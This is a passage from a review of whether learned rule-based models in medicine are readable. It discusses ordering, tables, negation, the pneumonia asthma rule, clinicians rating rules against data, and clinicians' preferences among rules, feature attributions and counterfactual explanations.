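Rules also seem harder to use when they have to be read in order. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) gave 66 students on a machine learning course five kinds of rule-based model that predicted credit card default, and asked them to work out each model's prediction for two people. Students made the most mistakes with a rule list, whose rules were joined by "else if". The list had about 15 conditions, fewer than half as many as one of the models they used more accurately, so its length doesn't explain the errors. Wang suspects the ordering, but the models differed in other ways too. Lage and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list.

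In the two sets that Wang's students used most accurately, a single matching rule was enough for a positive prediction, so a student could stop at the first match. Readers of a Tsetlin machine or the Leiden intensive care model have to find every matching rule and combine the results, so these findings don't show that every unordered model is easy.

A developer can also present the same logic as a tree, which the reader follows from branch to branch, or as a decision table, which lists combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and two kinds of written rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule...* (2011). People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most people preferred them.

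Other comparisons gave different results. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reviews one study in which trees supported decisions better than tables, and another in which structured if-then-else text worked better than either when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. The best format may depend on the question. A tree makes it easy to follow one patient to a prediction, but to see who is at high risk, the reader has to trace back every branch that ends in "high risk".

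### Lining up the conditions

Much of the advantage of a table may come from its columns. Written as text, two of the earlier bladder cancer clauses mention the number of tumours in different places, so a reader has to search for it. In a table, it is always in the same column:

| Tumours | Hospital stay | Age | Smoker | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 3 | over 3 days | | | for recurrence |
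| | | over 65 | yes | for recurrence |
| 3 or fewer | | | no | against recurrence |

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested this layout with 338 people recruited online from the United States and Britain. Everyone saw the same 18 rules, each with up to three conditions, which an algorithm had learned from diabetes data. The team renamed inputs such as age and body mass index after minerals so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. One group read ordinary text, another read the same text in columns, a third saw coloured symbols in columns, and a fourth saw columns with both symbols and text.

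People took about 40 seconds to find the most common prediction for someone with a given value, such as high calcium, when the rules were in ordinary text. They took 18 to 19 seconds less when the rules were in columns, with or without symbols. In a second task, people started from a prediction and looked for the values that usually led to it. They were about 7 seconds faster with columns of text than with ordinary text, and 10 to 11 seconds faster with columns that used symbols. Accuracy hardly changed in either task.

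This is a large gain from a change that doesn't alter the model, but both tasks required people to compare many rules. Someone who wants to read just one rule may do worse with columns, because Yuan and colleagues note that its conditions can end up far apart. The problem would grow with the number of inputs. The lymphedema model described below has 79, so its table would be very wide and mostly empty.

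### NOT and AND

Many learned rules contain negated conditions. Tsetlin machines use them, and most other rule-learning algorithms can produce them, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), which applies findings from psychology to learned rules. The review recommends leaving "not" out of displayed rules wherever possible, because negation slows reasoning and people sometimes forget the "not". This advice is based on experiments with ordinary language, and the review calls for urgent research on negation in learned rules.

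Studies of ordinary language suggest that negation may make rules harder to understand. According to research summarized in *Contrary to Expectations*, people generally take longer to read negative sentences than positive ones and make more errors with them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Verifying Negative Sentences* that experiments have often found people slower to confirm a true negative sentence than to reject a false one, while the reverse holds for positive sentences. One explanation, which *The Processing of Negation and Polarity* describes as still under debate, is that readers first work out the positive statement and then reverse it.

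To see that the clause "NOT smoker AND NOT more than three tumours" fires, a doctor must confirm two negative statements, which is slow, and then remember that the clause votes against recurrence. The negations could also make the clause harder to remember later. *Scaffolding the human partner by contrastive guidance in an explanatory human-robot dialogue* cites studies in which negation made information harder to recall and even led people to do the opposite of what they had been told.

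Negation adds less difficulty, and sometimes none, when the reader already has the positive statement in mind. Doctors routinely ask whether a patient smokes or has a fever, so "no fever" may be easy for them to understand, while "NOT more than three tumours" could still be awkward.

People also differ in whether they accept the absence of something as a reason. In a small user study in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), participants judged rules that classify texts by the words in them. One participant rarely based decisions on the absence of a word, and so dismissed most rules that contained NOT. Doctors may be more accepting, since the absence of a symptom often helps them rule out a disease.

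Developers can reword many negations without changing the model, for instance by replacing "not more than three tumours" with "three tumours or fewer". They first need to check how the software treats missing data. If it stores an unknown number of tumours as "not more than three", a doctor who reads "three or fewer" will wrongly assume somebody counted them.

Readers can also misunderstand "and". "Smokers and patients over 65" could mean everyone in either group, so the review recommends joining whole statements, as in "the patient smokes and the patient is over 65", which has only one meaning. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) tested whether misreading "and" also makes longer rules seem more believable. The review also warns that readers may treat all the conditions in a rule as equally important. A doctor reading clause C149 could easily give the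 hospital stay as much weight as the number of tumours. The review suggests showing how strongly each condition predicts the outcome and putting the strongest first.

### From 207 rules to a list of factors

Some models have so many rules that better wording or layout isn't enough to make them easy to understand. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts arm lymphedema, a swelling of the arm that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. The data covered 4,177 women, of whom 259 (6.2%) developed lymphedema. The underlying model is a group of 30 neural networks, from which a program extracted 207 rules with an average of 3.5 conditions each. Several rules can apply to the same woman.

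The team tried to make this output readable by replacing the rules with a short list of factors. Together with clinicians, they first grouped the model's 79 inputs into 29 factors, so that several codes for smoking, for example, became "Smoker". They then scored each factor with a method adapted from search engines. Apart from a constant and a final rescaling, the score of factor *i* in rule *j* is

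score = *w*ⱼ × (*n*ᵢⱼ / *d*ⱼ) × (*s*ᵢ / *s*)

Here *w*ⱼ is the rule's coverage (the number of cases it applies to) divided by the total coverage of all the rules that apply to this patient. The next term is the share of the rule's inputs that belong to the factor, and the last is the share of the applicable rules that mention the factor. The factor's final score is the highest it gets from any one rule.

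Suppose three rules apply to a woman, and the largest has half the total coverage. If body mass index (BMI) is one of that rule's two inputs and also appears in one of the other rules, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.17. If smoking appears only in the third rule, which has a quarter of the coverage and two inputs, it scores 0.25 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.04. BMI therefore ranks above smoking.

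Umbrico and colleagues showed 29 people the output for four realistic patient profiles in three forms: the raw rules, a radar chart of the factors and a list of the factors with percentages. Participants rated each form from 1 to 5.

| Display | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of factors | 3.85 | 3.82 |

Both summaries scored significantly higher than the rules on both questions, and scores did not differ significantly between AI experts and non-experts. This counts against the view that rules are readable simply because they are rules. But the participants were a convenience sample, and the team recorded nothing about them beyond whether they were AI experts. The paper gives health professionals as an example of non-experts but does not report whether any took part.

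The ratings also don't show that anyone understood the model better, since nobody had to predict its output. The summaries may even make the output harder to predict in some cases. A percentage next to "BMI" omits the rule's threshold and its other conditions, and a reader would need both to work out what the model would predict for a slightly lighter patient.

The three displays differed in several ways, including grouping, scoring and visual design. Umbrico and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference raised the ratings.

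They did test the scoring separately for faithfulness, meaning how well a ranking identifies the inputs that drive the prediction. For 3,670 of the women, they replaced the highest-ranked input with another patient's value, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and measured the average fall in the score for the predicted class. A larger fall means a more faithful ranking. The average fall was 0.259 for their weighted scores, 0.299 for a simple count of how often each input appeared in the applicable rules, and 0.378 for SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. A random order produced a fall of 0.039. The test used a predictor the team had rebuilt from the extracted rules, so it doesn't show how faithful any of these rankings is to the original neural networks.

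The weighting therefore made the explanation somewhat less accurate, and there is no evidence that it made the explanation easier to read. Participants never saw a list of grouped factors ranked by plain counts, which they might have liked just as much. Simplifying could also reduce accuracy more than these figures suggest, because the test used the 79 separate inputs and did not measure the effect of grouping them into 29 factors.

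### Doctors with little time

Doctors, like the lay people in the experiments, will probably find rules harder to understand when they have more lines, unfamiliar terms that need looking up, or conditions scattered across the text. Readers of such rules have to search more and keep more in mind, and medical training is unlikely to change that. Time pressure would probably make these effects worse. When Lage and colleagues tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply because people preferred to guess as time ran out. The researchers expect that changes that only slowed their participants would cause mistakes in people with a deadline.

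We can't be confident that the reading times from these experiments apply to other models. If each clause of the 80-clause bladder cancer model added as much time as a line did in the clinical experiments, reading them all would take an extra minute and a half at the 2019 rate and more than four minutes at the 2018 rate. Either would be a lot for a doctor with four minutes per patient. But nobody in those experiments saw more than ten lines or had to add up votes. Doctors would also use the same model repeatedly and might learn where to look, whereas each alien in the experiments came with new rules. Practice may help less with negation. Research cited in *Scaffolding the human partner by contrastive guidance in an explanatory human-robot dialogue* found that people often still process it slowly after many encounters.

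The high accuracy in these experiments is not a reliable estimate of how accurate doctors would be, because Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, mainly for failing the practice questions, and the rest had nothing else to attend to.

Doctors also have medical knowledge, which the experiments deliberately excluded. When Yuan and colleagues piloted their diabetes rules with the real names of the inputs, even lay people could answer by intuition and paid little attention to the rules. Doctors know far more about diabetes, so they could often predict a sensible model's output without reading its rules. They might also miss a rule that contradicts what they expect.

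## Can medical experts spot a wrong rule by reading it?

If experts could find a model's faulty rules before a hospital installed it, readable rules would protect patients even if doctors on the ward never read them. But some faults are hard to see. A rule may come from chance in a small sample or from a coding error in the records. It may also describe a real pattern and still mislead anyone who acts on it, as in the best-known example.

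### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients, because a less accurate, rule-based model had learned from the same data that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

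The pattern was real because these high-risk patients had received aggressive intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The project required predicting how these patients would do at home, but the records showed how they did in intensive care.

Whether the rule is wrong therefore depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says a model with this pattern is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

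"You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule," Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, his account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors worked out where the pattern probably came from.

The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers risk. The team could have fixed that, for instance by retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but it could not know what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same rule about asthma, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

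The case shows that reading a rule can expose a danger that accuracy tests miss because the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients, but it doesn't show how many such rules readers overlook. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The model adds up a risk score for each input, and doctors can view these scores as graphs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The original project team had not recognized the last two problems.

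The graphs also showed that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database stored normal or unmeasured rates that way. A rule with the condition "heart rate below 50" would have covered nearly all of these patients, and a cardiologist could not have spotted the problem by reading the rule.

### Conditions that point the wrong way

The asthma rule contains a condition that pushes the prediction in the opposite direction from what doctors expect. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, found many more such conditions in rules that screen for early dementia using patients' answers to two memory tests. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

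Algorithms produce such rules for two reasons. First, they add conditions one at a time, so the last conditions in a rule are based on the few patients who meet all the earlier ones, and chance patterns are common in small groups. Second, several conditions may fit the data about equally well, and the algorithm can then pick an absurd one over a sensible one.

Pazzani and colleagues used monotonicity constraints to keep rules from including conditions that point the wrong way. A user states which way each input should push the prediction, for example that more mistakes in recalling an address can only suggest impairment, and the algorithm ignores any condition that points the other way. Over 50 random splits of the data, the rule lists were 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The unconstrained lists had an average of 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong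 way. When the researchers reversed all the constraints, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss that a model's conditions pointed the wrong way.

In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), Pazzani's team asked medical experts how willing they would be to use each rule in practice. The rules came from the dementia data and a second dataset on the risk of intellectual disability. On average, the experts were more willing to use rules learned with the constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others. Experts evidently react to conditions that point the wrong way. But the study didn't test whether they could tell good rules from bad ones, or how they would respond to a surprising rule that was more accurate than the familiar one.

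The constraints also work for larger models that are not made of rules. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Some of their unconstrained models predicted better survival for a later stage of cancer than for an earlier one. The team surveyed clinicians about which way each input should affect the prediction and built the answers into an XGBoost model without reducing its performance. In a randomized experiment, they showed clinicians how the two versions made predictions for individual patients. Clinicians saw the difference between the models more clearly when the predictions were further apart, so a reader who checks a few typical patients may miss a fault that matters only for unusual ones.

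A hospital can thus remove many backward conditions without asking anyone to read the finished rules. This would not have fully solved the asthma problem, though. Requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would have removed the rule, but the model would then have assigned asthmatic patients an average risk, when their risk at home was much higher. That risk could not be estimated from the data because almost all of these patients had received intensive treatment.

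### Rating rules without seeing the data

Constraints need someone to know the right direction beforehand, and they apply to one input at a time. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, developed a test for whole rules, which any team with a rule-based model and a few willing clinicians could copy:

1. Learn the rules. The team trained small decision trees on 24,508 intensive care cases from one Boston hospital, turned the branches into rules, and used LASSO to select the 126 that best predicted death in hospital.
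2. Present each rule as a group of patients. Clinicians saw the typical value and range of each input for the group, next to the same figures for all patients. They did not see how many in the group had died.
3. Ask clinicians to rate the group's risk from 1 (much lower than for all patients) to 5 (much higher), and average their ratings.
4. Rank the rules by average rating, rank them again by actual death rate, and subtract: difference = rank in the data − rank by clinicians.
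5. Go back to the records for the rules with the largest differences in either direction.

Fifteen clinicians rated the risk for all 126 rules, which took them 41 minutes on average. Their ratings were mostly sound, since the groups they rated as riskier did die more often. The study also compared each rule's risk rank from the clinicians with its rank in the data. The largest negative difference was −49, which is the result if clinicians ranked a rule 100th and it ranked 51st in the data. The team then looked into the strongest disagreements.

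| Group of patients | Clinicians' rating of the risk | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very low coma score | too high | The database gave the lowest score to patients with a breathing tube |
| Good blood oxygen, fast pulse | too low | Most patients with an oxygen reading had a breathing tube |
| Over about 75, otherwise stable | too high | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High urea or bilirubin | too low | Clinicians underestimated the effect of these blood values |

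A low coma score normally means a patient is gravely ill. But staff can't test the responses of a patient with a breathing tube, and the database recorded such patients as if they had failed the test. Among patients with a low score, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

The oxygen problem was harder to find. More than half of the patients had no oxygen reading, so the team had filled in the average for them. Nearly all of those patients had no breathing tube, while 60% of the patients with a real reading had one. A rule that required oxygen just above the average therefore selected mostly patients with tubes. Of these, 13% died, compared with 4.6% of patients with equally good oxygen and no tube. The model was using oxygen as a proxy for the tube, which the dataset didn't record.

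Oxygen was also the most important input both for a model trained on the data and for the clinicians' ratings. A doctor who saw only a list of important inputs would have had no reason to object, but the rules revealed the problem because they linked good oxygen to a high death rate.

The clinicians were wrong in two of the four disagreements in the table. A team can therefore use large differences to choose which rules to check, but it needs other evidence to determine who is wrong. Gennatas and colleagues, for example, needed a later release of the database to confirm the problem with the tubes.

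They also tested whether deleting disputed rules improves a model. It didn't help on new patients from the same years, but removing the most disputed rules improved predictions for later patients, and for the original patients after the database's managers recoded some of the inputs. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made predictions worse again, because too little of the model was left.

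The method can miss two kinds of problem. A confounder that pushes the death rate in the direction clinicians expect causes no disagreement, so nobody investigates it. The clinicians also rated how ill each group was, not how the rule affects the prediction. The model adds up the weights of all the rules that apply to a patient, so a rule about very ill patients can have a negative weight if other rules raise those patients' scores too far. A clinician could agree that the group is at high risk without knowing that the rule lowers the predicted risk.

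### The same test in children's intensive care

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with a model that predicts whether a child will successfully come off a ventilator 12 hours later. The team asked 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists to rate 46 rules. The ratings explained about two thirds of the variation in the actual success rates (R² = 0.66). Deleting the three most disputed rules raised the AUROC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain the team considers unlikely to matter clinically. The team found no major errors in the data.

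The most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. In the training data, none of them came off the ventilator successfully in the next 12 hours, so the rule ranked lowest. The experts ranked it 43rd out of 46, where 46th was best. Both rankings may have been wrong. The success rate for the same rule was 20% in the hospital's later patients and 40% at the second hospital, so the 0% rate was partly a fluke or specific to the training patients. But Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts also misread the rule. A child whom doctors consider ready after 12 hours probably has healthy lungs, but the rule covered every child at the 12-hour mark, and most of them were not ready.

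Some of the experts' agreement with the rules may be circular. The model counted a case as unsuccessful if nobody had tried to remove the tube, so it mainly predicted when clinicians decide to remove the tube. Experts who found the rules sensible may partly have been recognizing their own habits in them, whether or not those habits are good for the child.

The procedure also takes longer for larger models. Clinicians spent roughly 20 to 26 seconds on each rule in the two studies. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes an intensive care warning system that still had 389 rules after LASSO reduced them from 3,198. At the same speed, one clinician would need two to three hours to rate them all.

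### Why a plausible rule can be false

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* distinguishes three things people often mean by a "readable" rule. A rule is comprehensible if people can apply it correctly, justifiable if it fits what they already know, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. For example, the rule "The temperature rises on odd-numbered days" is comprehensible but implausible.

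The paper reports a test of whether people find shorter rules more plausible, as many developers assume. In the test, 390 people recruited online made nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules on four subjects. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and on two subjects they somewhat preferred longer ones.

One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a detailed description as more likely than a broader one that includes it. "Smoker with a chronic cough and recent weight loss" brings a real patient to mind more easily than "smoker" does, even though fewer people fit it. Preferring the longer rule can be reasonable, because an extra condition can make a prediction more accurate, but it is a mistake to treat the vivid picture as evidence that the rule is true.

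The paper also connects plausibility to other known biases. People tend to favour things whose names they recognize and pay too little attention to sample size, so a rule that was right for 9 of 10 patients can look as convincing as one that was right for 900 of 1,000. These links come from general psychology studies, whose participants were not doctors judging medical rules.

Medical training protects doctors from some of these errors, since they know which conditions are irrelevant. But they can't tell whether a new rule is true from its wording, which doesn't show how many patients the rule came from, how they were treated or how the hospital coded their records. With only the wording, experts can only compare the rule with what they already believe, so they will sometimes accept false rules that fit their beliefs and reject true ones that don't.

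Suppose a model has 100 rules, and 10 of them come from bad data. Five of those 10 contradict medical knowledge, and the other five fit it. Of the 90 sound rules, nine are surprising, either because they describe something medicine hasn't yet established or because the expert is out of date. An expert who rejects every surprising rule will delete five bad rules and nine good ones, and leave five bad rules in the model. These figures are invented, but both errors have real counterparts. The clinicians in Gennatas and colleagues' study would have wrongly rejected rules about urea and bilirubin, whose effects on mortality were already known. The legal experts in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study trusted a biased model when its rules included familiar inputs.

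Experts are therefore more useful for choosing which rules to investigate than which to delete. A team can also check some of the rules that nobody questioned, since that is the only way to find the five bad ones that looked normal. The remaining rules can still be wrong about an individual patient, which is a separate problem for the treating doctor.

### Comparing a model with a clinical protocol

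Another approach replaces the expert with a written protocol of rules that clinicians already follow. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, propose two measures and try them on diabetes data from 768 women. Their protocol predicts diabetes if body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and blood glucose is at least 126, and no diabetes if BMI is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100.

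Relative accuracy is the share of the protocol's correct predictions that the model also gets right:

relative accuracy = patients whom both protocol and model classify correctly ÷ patients whom the protocol classifies correctly

If the protocol is right about 200 women and the model is right about 190 of them, the relative accuracy is 95%. The other ten matter because the model would introduce mistakes that the hospital doesn't make now.

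Explanation similarity compares the reasons for the predictions. For an opaque model, researchers first need to extract rules. They then divide each input into intervals at every threshold that appears in either set of rules, and mark each interval 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an extracted rule predicts diabetes when BMI is at least 25 and glucose is at least 126:

| Rule | BMI under 25 | BMI 25 to 30 | BMI 30 or over | Glucose under 100 | Glucose 100 to 126 | Glucose 126 or over |
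|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extracted rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Together, the two rules include three intervals, and they share two of them, so their similarity is 2/3 by the Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap. The final score is the average similarity over all patients, using the rule that applies to each.

Sirocchi and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with one whose training gave extra weight to patients whom the protocol classifies correctly. The two were about equally accurate overall, but the second had higher relative accuracy, and the rules extracted from it were closer to the protocol. Its training rewarded roughly these results, so they show that the measures can detect the difference between the networks, but not that the second is better for patients.

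Both measures depend on the protocol being right, and Sirocchi and colleagues note that relative accuracy ignores every patient for whom the protocol is wrong or makes no prediction. A doctor might want a model for a patient such as a woman with a BMI of 33 and a glucose of 115, who meets neither rule. A model that copied the protocol exactly would have perfect relative accuracy but give the doctor no new information.

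Researchers can also introduce errors when they turn a protocol into code. The diabetes dataset records blood glucose two hours after a glucose drink, when the diagnostic threshold is 200 mg/dL. The coded protocol instead applies 126 mg/dL, the usual threshold for blood taken after fasting. A model whose predictions closely matched these rules would be matching a cut-off meant for a different test.

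Agreement with guidelines is even weaker evidence if developers used those guidelines to choose the rules. *Machine learning models' assessment* describes a cardiovascular risk model whose rules were derived from data and then sent to a clinical partner for validation, and calls it critical that the rules also align with clinical guidelines. Alignment may well help doctors accept the rules, but a team that discards rules for conflicting with the guidelines can't then cite agreement as evidence that the model is correct. To find out whether a model is right where it departs from a protocol, researchers need to know what happened to the patients affected and, as the asthma rule showed, how doctors had treated them.

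## Do clinicians prefer rules to other explanations?

A hospital that has checked a model still has to choose what explanation its staff will see beside each prediction. The main alternatives to rules are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution scores how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. For the woman with bladder cancer, it might show a long bar for her five tumours and a shorter bar in the opposite direction for having a consultant surgeon. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the prediction, such as "with two tumours instead of five, the model would predict no recurrence".

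In studies that asked clinicians to compare rules with other explanations, most preferred attributions. But nearly all of these clinicians saw rules that a program had extracted from an opaque model, and they mostly gave opinions instead of using the explanations to make decisions.

### How nurses and physicians rated three explanations

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared all three types in a study of 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. The study used a neural network that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The network was trained on 284,302 admissions, and its 55 inputs include vital signs and laboratory results from different times.

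The team created five synthetic cases. It took the records of real patients whose predicted risk was around the top 5% and altered some of the values to make the patients look sicker. A clinician on the team confirmed that the cases were realistic and looked high risk. Each participant then went through the same steps for every case:

1. Learn that the model had flagged the patient as high risk, and read a table of the patient's values over time.
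2. Rank the five features that best indicated the danger.
3. Look at the three explanations one at a time, in random order.
4. After each one, change the ranking if it seemed wrong, and rate statements about trust and understanding from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

The rules came from Anchors, a method that searches for conditions that are enough to keep the model's prediction the same. One rule required lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, at 25.8 hours, a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and delivered oxygen above 21%. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so the last condition just means the patient was receiving extra oxygen.

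| Average over all cases | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that it raised trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Agreed that it improved understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Agreed that the explanation itself was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features re-ranked after seeing it | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored significantly higher than rules on all four measures after the team adjusted for the case, the order of the explanations and the participants' backgrounds. The differences were small, though. For trust, the adjusted gap was 0.21 points on a scale from −2 to +2. At the end of the survey, participants also rated each type of explanation in general. Attributions again scored higher on trust (0.74 versus 0.41), but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants said they understood rules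 (0.82) almost as well as attributions (0.85).

The written comments were less favorable to rules. Of the 25 comments about rules, five were positive, 12 were negative and most of the rest were mixed. Of the 24 comments about attributions, 15 were positive. Comments about counterfactuals were no more favorable than those about rules, with 15 of 23 negative.

Every participant saw all three explanations for every case, and no group saw only the predictions. Brown and colleagues can therefore compare the explanations with one another but not with predictions shown without an explanation. Participants also judged for themselves whether an explanation had raised their trust, and some may have agreed because the question suggested it.

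All five patients were also high risk, and a clinician had checked that they looked high risk. More trust was therefore never a mistake, and an explanation that made people trust every prediction, right or wrong, would have received the best score. The study also didn't test how clinicians react to a rule that labels a patient as safe, and wrongly labelling a patient as safe may be the more dangerous error on a ward.

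The ranking changes show that the explanations influenced what clinicians considered important, but not whether the new rankings were better, because there was no correct ranking to compare them with. Clinicians also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the model would do for another patient. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test of that skill, students predicted the model more accurately with an anchor than with an attribution. The explanation people like best may therefore not be the one that best helps them predict the model.

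The attributions' lead may also come partly from how they were displayed. Participants saw attributions as bars on graphs of the patient's measurements over time, while the rules were plain text. The graphs showed the five features with the largest scores and every feature that appeared in the other two explanations, so clinicians could see every feature in the rule and how it had changed since admission.

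*Human-centered XAI* (Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues, 2021) had studied the same three types of explanation with paediatricians, as part of a case study on designing explanations for a diagnostic system. Brown and colleagues point out that the predictions and explanations in that study were handmade. A person writing a rule by hand is unlikely to include a condition such as "at 20.4 hours", so clinicians may react more favourably to handmade rules than to an algorithm's rules.

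### Too short or too long

Heart specialists' comments help to explain why Anchors rules do badly. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany, 12 of them cardiologists, about a prototype that warns of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction for one patient. Twelve ranked SHAP, the attribution method, first. Ten ranked the Anchors rule last, and two ranked it first.

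The model used seven laboratory values, but the rule included only two. Ten of the participants found the rule too simple or too obvious to be relevant. One said, "I already knew that," and another objected that the rule reduced the patient to two numbers.

An anchor isn't meant to list everything the model used, so a cardiologist who expects a full list of reasons will find it incomplete.

Most of the participants could still imagine a use for the rule. They liked that they could read it in seconds, and one wanted to remember its thresholds as a cue to look more closely. Others thought it would suit a letter to a general practitioner, or a doctor working outside their own specialty. A general practitioner may learn something from the rule that a cardiologist already knows. The participants saw only one rather obvious rule, so the specialists might also have responded better to a more surprising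 one.

Longer rules have the opposite problem. The rules in Brown and colleagues' study had fewer than four conditions on average, but 32 of the 38 participants who answered the question would have preferred a short list of only the most important conditions. In *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), an interview study with 11 Dutch clinicians, two of the ten who discussed rules said that a large number of rules might be too complicated to use on the spot. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of a 301-rule version of the lymphedema model. As with the later 207-rule version, participants found the summaries easier to interpret and more useful than the raw rules.

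A specialist may learn nothing new from a rule short enough to use on a busy ward. Attributions partly avoid this problem because a bar chart can show seven inputs and still be useful to someone who reads only the longest bar, whereas readers need all of a rule's conditions to know when it applies.

### Emergency doctors and decision trees

Preferences also vary between specialties. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a patient with COVID-19 needs to stay in hospital or can go home. Five emergency physicians and five infectious disease specialists in Pavia, Italy, each assessed 10 real cases. Each of the 50 cases went to two clinicians, giving 100 assessments.

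For each patient, the clinicians saw explanations from three methods:

- SHAP scores for an opaque model, gradient boosting.
- A decision tree from AraucanaXAI, a method that creates artificial patients similar to the real one and grows a tree that imitates the opaque model for them. The patient's path through the tree can be read as an if-then rule.
- A Bayesian network, a separate and transparent model that represents how the inputs and the outcome depend on one another.

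Clinicians preferred SHAP overall. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their assessments, but the emergency physicians were more divided, with 44% for SHAP and 36% for the extracted tree. One emergency physician, thinking aloud as he worked, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

These percentages come from very few people. Each specialty made 50 assessments, and one doctor accounts for 20 percentage points. Among emergency physicians, SHAP and the tree differ by only four assessments. The result is a reason to test trees with more emergency physicians, but it doesn't establish that emergency physicians in general like trees.

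The tree also took longer to read. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent more than 30 seconds on an average tree, compared with 17 seconds on the SHAP chart. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort may encourage critical thinking. The extra time could equally mean that the tree was harder to follow, and the study did not measure anything that would distinguish between these explanations.

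After each case, the clinicians said whether they agreed with the prediction. On average they agreed 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with every correct prediction, they must also have agreed with 36 of every 50 wrong ones, so they accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions.

The clinicians answered the question only once per case, after seeing all three explanations, so nobody can tell which one influenced the answer. We therefore can't blame the result on SHAP, the favourite, or on the tree, the more convincing argument. The researchers also didn't ask for a decision before showing the explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often with a bare prediction, or reached the same conclusion with no model.

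Two other features of the study make the 86% hard to interpret. The five correct predictions always came first, so each clinician had seen the model do well before it made a mistake. And a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. The think-aloud sessions suggested that the cases with wrong predictions were borderline, and that a reasonable doctor could have agreed with the model. The 86% is still a reason to worry about over-reliance, but it isn't evidence for or against rules.

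### Why four physicians wanted the rules removed

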